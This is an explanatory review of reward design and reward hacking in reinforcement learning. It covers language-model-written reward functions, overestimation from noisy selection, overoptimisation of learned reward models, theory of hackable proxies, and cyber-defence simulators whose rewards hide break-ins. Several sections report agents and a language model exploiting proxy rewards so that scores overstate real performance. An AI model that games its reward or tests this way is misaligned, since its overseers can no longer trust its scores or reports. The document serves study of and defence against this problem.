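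With rewards that the model wrote in one attempt, agents succeeded in 58% of DoorKey episodes on average, but this average combined rewards that worked almost perfectly with others that hardly worked at all. Retraining on the same reward changed the result very little. The researchers found three kinds of fault:

- **Reward flooding.** One function added 0.02 for every forward step, so 50 steps earned as much as a final reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
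- **Misunderstanding the environment.** Some functions used the wrong numbers for actions or referred to information that didn't exist.
- **Weak shaping.** In rarer cases, the bonuses seemed too small to guide the agent.

The repair method trained an agent for 500 episodes on the new reward and then applied simple rules. If the average reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%, it warned the model that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The model could revise the reward up to three times before the full training run.

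The table gives average success rates on DoorKey and on KeyCorridor, a task that involves finding a way through a corridor of rooms:

| Source of the reward | DoorKey (8 × 8) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |
| Written by the model in one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using numerical results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
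| Revised using results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using results, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of common faults accounts for much of the gain. Adding a diagnosis of the particular reward raised the averages further, but with ten runs per condition that difference could be due to chance, as could the gap between the full method and choosing the best of three attempts.

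In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and a complete description of the environment before their first attempt. All the resulting functions passed checks for invalid actions and missing information. Further revision raised Claude Opus 5's average on KeyCorridor from 84% to nearly 100%, but lowered the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's from 52% to 47%. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Better instructions at the start may therefore have mattered more than later revision.

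The warnings could also be wrong. In a small test on KeyCorridor, removing the warning about uncompleted tasks raised average success from 71% to 100%. In two simulated running tasks, the environment never reported success, so high rewards coincided with a recorded success rate of zero and triggered a false alarm every time. These alarms led the model to delete useful reward terms. On one of these tasks, the revised rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 from training on the original reward for the same number of episodes. A new rule based on whether returns were falling or flat stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

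### Comparing rewards at the right time

Even a correct success measure can favour the wrong reward if the comparison happens too early. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) compares candidate rewards by copying a partly trained policy, training each copy briefly on a different candidate, and then measuring each copy's task success. Because every copy starts with the same skills, differences between them are less likely to come from a lucky start.

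In the FrankaCabinet task, a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. Early comparisons of rewards were unstable or favoured a dense reward that helped the arm get started, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the task itself. Early tests give little information about the second reward because a weak policy rarely reaches the situations where it is useful.

This suggests training on the dense reward first and then switching. These are average success scores from eight runs:

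| Training | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task-based reward, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for a short warm-up, then task-based | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for twice as long, then task-based | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training explains much of the gain in the peak, but not the higher final score. Even the best schedule ended with less than half its peak success, and results varied a lot between runs.

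Wu and colleagues tried two sets of rewards written by language models and found that the best schedule differed between them. A short warm-up raised the average peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with the first set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with the second. When they chose a schedule for the second set on some runs and tested it on others, they chose no warm-up. They report two different results for schedule selection on this set, 0.298 and 0.125, so the second set provides weak evidence either way. Switching rewards automatically during training did worse than a fixed schedule.

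### Faults that the feedback does not show

All these methods depend on feedback that differs from the reward. Wang and colleagues could detect reward flooding because a separate success flag stayed low while the reward rose. If the flag had also counted forward steps, the feedback would have indicated success and the language model would have kept the faulty term. Revision can fix code that crashes, bonuses that are too small, and terms that lead the agent away from a correctly measured goal. It does not reliably fix a fault that leaves the feedback unchanged, and it tends to preserve one that improves the feedback.

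Repeated revision doesn't necessarily bring a reward closer to a benchmark's own reward. On the table-top tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one measure of the distance between the two rewards fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. A reward can differ from the benchmark's and still train better policies, so a better benchmark score is no evidence that the reward describes the task better.

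A search that uses a vision-language model in place of the benchmark score may also have trouble telling a good policy from a very good one. On low-scoring policies, the model's ratings agreed with the benchmark about as well as human ratings did. On high-scoring policies, the model's average difference from the benchmark nearly doubled to 0.42, while the human raters' stayed near 0.23.

Quick checks before training did not help much in the same study. One tested whether each reward gave an expert's demonstration a higher total than random behaviour, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates. A reward that gives too much credit for hopping backwards could easily pass this check, because an expert's walk would also score well.

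The researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the feedback includes naturalness. They haven't tested this. On the table-top tasks, where scores and human ratings agreed fairly well, a stronger search should mostly help. Where scores and ratings disagree, a designer can add the missing measure to the feedback, such as a limit on peak force for the care robot. But once the search uses that measure to choose rewards, the measure is no longer an independent check. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* kept its seven kinds of violation out of the reward, so they remained useful for testing.

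## How a reward comes to overstate performance

It is useful to keep some measures out of training because training finds the policies that score highest, and some of those do so only because the reward overstates their performance. The reward may omit a term or give one the wrong weight, or the sensors may miss an event. Random errors may raise one policy's score relative to the others, or the policy may reach situations in which the reward no longer matches the designer's goal.

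### Missing terms and wrong weights

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the reward counts only the attic. The robot then earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. This reversal cannot happen if the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom. A plan that earns more reward than another must then clean at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty.

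Wrong weights can cause the same reversals. Suppose the reward gives 1 for each room cleaned, but the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than both together. If the kitchen were worth 2, equal weights would still rank these two choices correctly. Equal weights would also do no harm if the robot had time for all three rooms, because it would clean them all, whereas a robot that earns nothing for the kitchen has no reason to clean it however much time it has.

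### Events the measurement misses

A reward with the right terms and weights can still overstate performance if its inputs are wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a city that measures traffic speed only on its highways, so a traffic controller can raise the measured speed by pushing congestion onto local streets. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear watered, and the proxy reward counts them as watered. Similarly, a reward that checks a network once per step misses a break-in that starts and ends between checks.

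The harm from missed collisions depends on whether the agent can influence which ones the sensors miss. If a car's sensors miss 5% of collisions at random, the average penalty is 5% too small, and the designer can correct it by raising the penalty's weight. If they miss every collision at the rear of the car, the agent receives no penalty for reversing into things, and raising the weight on detected collisions won't change that.

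### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

Suppose a designer tests 100 policies that are all worth 0. Each test adds a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest score. On average, that score overstates the policy's worth by about 2.5.

| Policies tested | Average score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
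| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

In practice some policies really are better than others. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 will score about 3.5 on average. About half of that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed values and errors, in which the real share of the apparent gain is

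$$\frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

Choosing the top scorer was still a good idea, since its true value averages about 1.8, compared with 0 for a random policy. But the designer would be wrong to take 3.5 as its true value. Testing every policy twice and averaging the scores halves the variance of the errors, which raises the share of the score that reflects true value from a half to two thirds.

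Rare, large errors do more damage. If each test has a 1% chance of a fault that adds 100 points, a search over 100 policies has a 63% chance of at least one such fault. The designer would then choose a policy only because its test went wrong. Testing the winner again on new episodes exposes the mistake, as with the ten policies in the first section.

#### The same effect in learned values

Q-learning, a common way to learn Q-values, makes this kind of choice at every update, because its target (the value it updates towards) includes the highest of its estimates for the next state. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) gives a simple case in which every action is worth 0 but the estimates scatter above and below 0, so their maximum is positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that when all actions in a state are equally good,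 the maximum is too high even if the errors cancel out exactly across the actions. For example, errors of +1 and −1 on two actions make the maximum too high by 1.

The errors also spread, because each state's estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it. If the maximum added 0.1 at every state, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and new experience never reduced these errors, the overestimate would build up to 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 9.9. An overestimate that is the same for every action doesn't affect the agent's choice, but an uneven one can keep the agent from learning the best policy. In either case, anyone who uses the agent's value estimates to predict its return will expect too much.

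Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets of estimates. It uses one to choose the next action and the other to estimate that action's value, much as a designer would retest a winning policy on new episodes. The chosen action is sometimes inferior, so the method can slightly underestimate the maximum, as *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN, a widely used version for neural networks, removes only part of the overestimation. Its second network is an older copy of the first, so the two tend to make similar errors.

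### Learned reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model makes errors, so this training also favors answers that it wrongly scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores "gold". They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers.

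They then optimised answers against each proxy by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, and by reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the policy from the original by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as the new policy produces more of the answers that were rare under the original. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

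If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Beyond that, the formula predicts that the chosen answers are worse than randomly picked ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

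Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in gold score, because with such noise a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average, though the gold score rises by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the kinds of answers on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They link the early shortfall mostly to noise and the later fall mostly to unfamiliar answers, but the experiment did not separate the two causes directly.

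Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The study treats the gold scores as the truth, so it doesn't cover errors in them, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

#### Later findings

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers. Penalising length changed the trade-off but did not prevent over-optimisation, so a known bias towards long answers does not fully explain it.

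Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the original policy is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

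Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the comparisons include about 600 answers relevant to a prompt, the logarithm is about 6.4, and increasing $K$ beyond that doesn't raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only about 17%. The problem is the same as with the 100 policies, except that the designer sees comparisons instead of scores. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a formula of this form accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in performance.

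Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern from their formula, in which going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

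Performance can also fall before a model is obviously exploiting its reward. In a training run in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of a language model's solutions that passed the proxy test rose to 0.86, while the share that passed a stricter gold test peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Sustained hacking began only around step 164. Between those two steps, the model increasingly produced honest solutions that passed the proxy test but only partly satisfied the gold test, so a monitor that looked only for cheating would have missed the start of the decline.

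### More capable agents

An agent that is better at finding rewarding behaviour might also be better at finding behaviour that the proxy reward scores too highly. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network and compared the proxy reward with the true reward as they had defined it.

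| Environment | Faults that lowered the true reward as networks grew | Faults that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes; average speed instead of commuting time; speed measured only near a merge | Too small a penalty for acceleration |
| Pandemic restrictions | Political cost left out | Too little weight on health |
| Riverraid, an Atari flying game | None | Too little weight on smooth movement; a penalty for shooting |
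| Insulin doses | Health risk instead of cost | None |

In the traffic and pandemic cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. For example, one agent controlled a car that had to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalised commuting time, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp.

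When the reward is average speed, keeping a car on the ramp can score higher than letting it merge. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone slows to 22 metres per second, the average speed is 22. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.8, even though one car never completes its trip. The flaw matters only once an agent discovers that it can stop, which may be why the change was so sudden. Results from smaller agents would have given a designer little warning.

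The insulin case is less clear. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had made cost the true reward, to represent a patient who struggles to pay. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator but made health the goal and treated a reward that put cost first as the faulty proxy. A policy that improved health at great expense would count as reward hacking in the first study and as a success in the second. People have to decide which reward is the goal, because the simulator can only show that the two conflict.

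Four of the nine faults did no harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better and survived longer, which earned more points even with a penalty for shooting. But longer training, another measure of capability, eventually lowered the true reward when the Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement.

Gao and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link between size and hacking. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes give only limited evidence, but together with the Riverraid result, this suggests that more capability is harmful when it lets the agent reach something the proxy overrates. A faulty reward may do no harm when the extra skill mostly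 helps with the real task.

### Whether a proxy can be completely safe

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never leads training in the wrong direction. Skalse and colleagues defined what that would require. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

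Two rewards are unhackable over a set of policies if no change from one policy in the set to another raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" states in its abstract that, over all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The theorem also exempts two rewards that rank every policy in the same order. Neither exception gives the designer a useful simplification, because a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from and a reward with the same ranking leaves out nothing that matters.

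The cleaning robot shows why randomness makes such a difference. A reward for the attic and bedroom was safe when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. Now compare these two policies:

| Policy | Reward for attic and bedroom | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cleans only the attic | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Without random choices, any gain in the proxy reward was worth at least one whole room, which was enough to make up for a dirty kitchen. With random choices, the gain can be arbitrarily small, so it may not make up for a dirty kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

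A hackable proxy can still be useful. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce either policy and the difference between them is tiny. Getting a weight wrong by a thousandth can be enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that we can't tell from hackability whether the policy training produces will do well or badly. Skalse and colleagues agree that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

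The result also changes if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues show that, as long as the policies in a finite set don't all behave identically, every reward function can be paired with another useful one that ranks the policies differently but leaves the pair unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. It proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired reward and the true one are unhackable relative to that set. A designer needs to know whether the new policy is better than the old one, and this result comes much closer to answering that.

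### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy reward with some ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, average speed seems a good measure of traffic flow because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore call a reward an $r$-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions of a reference policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

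Under this definition, the proxy can be badly wrong in situations the reference policy seldom reaches. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, and cars block a ramp in one step in 10,000. In those steps the proxy is 3 standard deviations above its average and the true reward is 10 below. These steps lower the correlation by only 0.003, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary driving would hardly notice. But a policy that always blocks the ramp gains 3 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses 10 of true reward.

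#### The bound

Laidlaw and colleagues compare where policies spend their time. A policy's occupancy measure, $\mu$, gives the discounted share of time that it spends in each combination of state and action. The distance between a new policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$ is the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

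This is zero if both policies divide their time in the same way, and it becomes very large if the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did. Let $T$ be the gain in true reward over the reference policy and $P$ the gain in proxy reward. Both are averages per step, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

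The gain in true reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus an allowance for the new policy's distance from the reference policy, all divided by the correlation between the two rewards. The allowance is needed because the proxy consists of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Under the reference policy, the remainder makes no difference on average. A new policy can raise its proxy reward by spending more time in situations where the remainder is high, but this moves it away from the reference policy. The allowance is the most proxy reward it can gain this way at a given distance.

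With $r = 0.8$, a policy that gains 0.5 in proxy reward while $\sqrt{\chi^2} = 0.6$ must gain at least (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.8 = 0.175 in true reward. For the policy that always blocks the ramp, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 100 and the bound is about −71, which is too low to be useful. The bound also applies only to policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches.

The bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is higher. The usual practice with language models is instead to penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action, but small differences in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can eventually push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues tried to detect faulty policies by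 comparing their actions with a trusted policy's, but each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one of five tests.

#### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and in the tomato world, and they trained a language model with a learned reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

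| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on time spent | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

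Without a penalty, training made every policy much worse than the reference. The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented this in all five environments. With it, the traffic and insulin policies gained more than four fifths of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but the pandemic policy gained only about a tenth. The two penalties performed almost equally well on the language model, where each episode is a single answer, so limiting actions is the same as limiting time spent.

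These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward for each method. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. This is less of a problem for the $\chi^2$ penalty, which worked well over a wider range of strengths. Gao and colleagues had found less benefit from a KL penalty, which in their experiments had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

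A high correlation between proxy and true rewards after training does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 rollouts from each trained policy and usually found it strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. Correlation measures how the two rewards vary together around their averages for that policy, so it can stay high while the average true reward drops. Comparing the policy's true reward with the reference policy's reveals the loss.

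Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows. They also derive a tighter bound:

$$T \ge rP - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

For the policy that gains 0.5 in proxy reward, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.175 to about 0.20. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method, as expected, since their method trains for the worst case. They also report higher average rewards over a large range of correlations. The designer still has to supply a value for $r$, and estimating it requires some measurements of the true reward under the reference policy.

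## Network defence agents that look secure

Researchers in autonomous cyber defence, the automatic protection of computer networks, train agents in simulators that compute the reward once per step, so the reward does not reflect brief break-ins. In one such simulator, an agent can earn the highest possible return while the attacker breaks in on nine out of ten steps.

### The simulated task

Agents learn partly by making mistakes, so researchers train them on simulated networks instead of real ones. The defender, usually called blue, and the attacker, called red, take turns on a network of computers, called hosts. Red tries to take over one host after another. Blue chooses one action per step, such as scanning the network for intruders or removing red from a host by restoring it to its original state.

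Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), is a deliberately simple simulator of this kind. According to *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022), each host has only a few properties: how vulnerable it is, whether blue has cut it off from the network, whether red controls it, and whether blue knows that red controls it. An attacker with skill $k$ takes over a host with vulnerability $v$ with probability $k^2/(k + 1 - v)$, where both $k$ and $v$ range from 0 to 1. An attacker with a skill of 0.5 succeeds half the time against the most vulnerable hosts and about 17% of the time against the least vulnerable.

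In each step, red acts first, then blue, and then the simulator computes the reward. The reward therefore reflects the network after blue's repairs.

This simplicity makes Yawning Titan less realistic. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, describes it as highly abstracted, with actions that do not correspond to realistic ones.

### What each action costs

If defensive actions were free, the defender could keep the attacker out by disconnecting every host. Andrew and colleagues charge for actions to rule out such solutions, so somebody has to set the prices. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, list the main values from Yawning Titan's code:

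| Action or situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a host | 0 |
| Make a host safe | −0.5 |
| Reduce a host's vulnerability | −0.5, plus 4 times the reduction |
| Restore a host | −1 |
| Add a deceptive host | −8 |
| Isolate a host | −10 |
| More than 30% of hosts compromised | −1 for each compromised host |

Isolating a host lowers the defender's total reward as much as seven restorations, although its penalty is ten times as large, because the defender also gives up 0.5 whenever it acts instead of doing nothing. Isolating one host and then waiting for six steps earns −10 + 3 = −7, the same as restoring a host on seven steps in a row. Reducing a host's vulnerability by more than 0.25 earns more than doing nothing, even when there is no attacker.

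Because of the 30% threshold, a defender of a 50-host network receives no penalty when 15 hosts are compromised, but loses 16 points per step once a 16th is. On these values alone, a defender that sits idle with 15 compromised hosts gets the same reward as one that sits idle in a clean network. The full function has other conditions that might change some of these comparisons, but Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the sizes of the rewards. Users can replace these rewards, since Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* offers four built-in reward functions and lets users write their own.

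### A perfect return during constant attacks

For their experiments, Bates and colleagues connected the hosts in a line with a single entry point. The attacker attacks on 90% of steps and does nothing on the others, and its attacks always succeed. One of the rewards they tested gives the defender 1 for each step that ends with no compromised hosts, so the highest possible undiscounted return in a 100-step episode is 100.

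When the attacker moves first, a typical step goes like this:

1. The attacker takes over the entry host.
2. The defender restores it.
3. The simulator finds no compromised hosts and gives a reward of 1.

The trained agents restored a host on all 100 steps and earned a return of 100, although the attacker broke in about 90 times per episode. A step with a break-in ends with the same reward and observation as a step without one, so the usual record of an episode does not show which steps had break-ins.

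To count the hidden break-ins, Bates and colleagues propose a ground-truth score for each step:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\big(m_t^{\text{intra}},\; m_t^{\text{end}}\big)$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised hosts after the first of the step's two actions, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at the end of the step. If the attacker holds three hosts during a step and the defender recovers one, the score is 3. Lower scores are better, and the agents with a perfect return averaged 0.9.

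No defender could have scored lower under these conditions. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) had already pointed out in *Less is more?* that an attacker who moves first and always succeeds will hold at least one host on 90% of steps. The agents had found the best available policy, so the reward worked for training. It is misleading as a measure of security, because a reader who sees 100 out of 100 will assume that the attacker never got in.

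Reversing the turn order shows the same problem in the opposite direction. If the defender can only scan and restore, and moves first, the attacker acts last in each step. The best possible score is still 0.9, but the network is now clean at the end of only about 10% of steps, so the same reward gives a return of about 10. The return has fallen by 90% even though the attacker gets into as many hosts as before.

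How much a brief break-in matters depends on things the simulator leaves out. Its steps have no fixed length in real time, and restoring a host undoes everything the attacker did there. A real intruder might need only a few seconds to copy a password that remains useful after the host is restored. The ground-truth score also ignores the disruption from restoring a machine 100 times in 100 steps, which would make that machine useless to anyone who works on it.

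### Five rewards on networks of up to 50 hosts

Because the ground-truth score doesn't depend on the training reward, it can serve as an independent outcome measure for comparing agents trained on different rewards. Bates and colleagues compared five:

- **Sparse positive:** 1 for each step that ends with no compromised hosts.
- **Sparse negative:** −1 for each step that ends with every host compromised.
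- **Sparse positive-negative:** both of these together.
- **Dense negative:** −1 per compromised host at the end of each step.
- **Complex dense negative:** the same, plus charges for actions, such as 0.5 for restoring a host and 0.25 for placing a decoy.

The last of these is a simplified version of the rewards in common simulators. The networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 hosts. Besides the two fixed turn orders, the researchers tested one in which the first mover alternates from step to step, with a random start, so the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond. For each combination, they trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each for 1,000 episodes.

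They trained most of the agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. When the defender could scan, restore and place decoys, the average scores across all network sizes and turn orders were 2.00 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 2.69 for the sparse positive one. The dense rewards scored 6.29 and 6.21, and the sparse negative reward came last with 10.29. (The published breakdown by network size includes an impossible figure for the complex dense reward, 8.73 compromised hosts in a network of five. The overall average of 6.21 would fit a value of about 1.65 there, so it may still be right.)

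Most of the difference comes from large networks. With two hosts, every average lay between 0.60 and 1.19. These are the results with 50 hosts, where an optimal run is a training run that reached the best possible score:

| Reward | Attacker first: average score | Optimal runs | Defender first: average score | Optimal runs | Alternating: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 25 of 25 | 1.36 | 23 of 25 | 26.98 |
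| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 25 of 25 | 0.81 | 24 of 25 | 18.04 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 | 0 | 8.42 | 0 | 32.39 |
| Complex dense negative | 10.05 | 0 | 6.71 | 0 | 31.44 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 | 0 | 24.33 | 0 | 33.10 |

A defender that moves first can reach a score of 0 by using decoys to stop attacks before they succeed. The alternating order was much harder for agents trained on any of the rewards. The best sparse positive agent scored 0.94 in that order, but the average was 26.98, so at least some of the other agents lost more than half the network.

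#### Why a penalty for total defeat fails

The sparse negative reward gives the same score for losing one host as for losing 49 out of 50. Once the defender can hold a single host, it has nothing left to learn from. Bates and colleagues point out that any reward based only on bad outcomes has this weakness, because the signal weakens as the policy improves.

When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward had an average return of 0.0 to one decimal place, the highest possible, even though the attacker held an average of 9.3 hosts per step. This is a worse failure than the perfect return of 100, because the agents that scored 100 could not have defended the network any better. The agents here missed most of the available improvement, and this was not visible in their reward.

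#### When the dense reward did better

The sparse positive reward also needs the agent to reach the rewarded state often enough. In the 2025 study, Bates and colleagues tested a defender that moves first and has no decoys, so it can earn the reward only on the 10% of steps when the attacker does nothing. The sparse reward still worked best with five hosts, but from ten hosts upward the dense reward won:

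| Hosts | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

In the 2026 study, adding the penalty for total defeat solved this problem at ten hosts. All 25 agents trained on the combined reward reached the optimum, compared with 10 of the 25 trained on the sparse positive reward.

The choice of algorithm matters too. Bates and colleagues repeated the experiments with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. The two best sparse rewards again had the lowest overall averages, 1.12 and 1.48, against 3.80 for the simpler dense reward. But when the defender moved first and could use decoys, the simpler dense reward averaged 0.77, better than either sparse reward.

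### Sign, scale and sparseness

The three rewards that did worst with PPO contain only penalties, so their sign might have been the problem. To test this, Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, which then gave 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. Every episode has the same length, so this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. They also turned the dense penalty into a positive reward of 1 for each host that was still safe. These are the average scores with ten hosts and decoys:

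| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Same reward, shifted to 0 and −1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Dense negative | 1.82 | 1.48 | 6.33 |
| Same reward, made positive | 1.64 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

The sign of the reward made little difference. The shifted reward is non-zero in every situation except a clean network, so it is not sparse in the usual sense, yet it works about as well as the original. This suggests that the advantage comes from distinguishing only between clean and not clean, regardless of how many steps have a non-zero reward.

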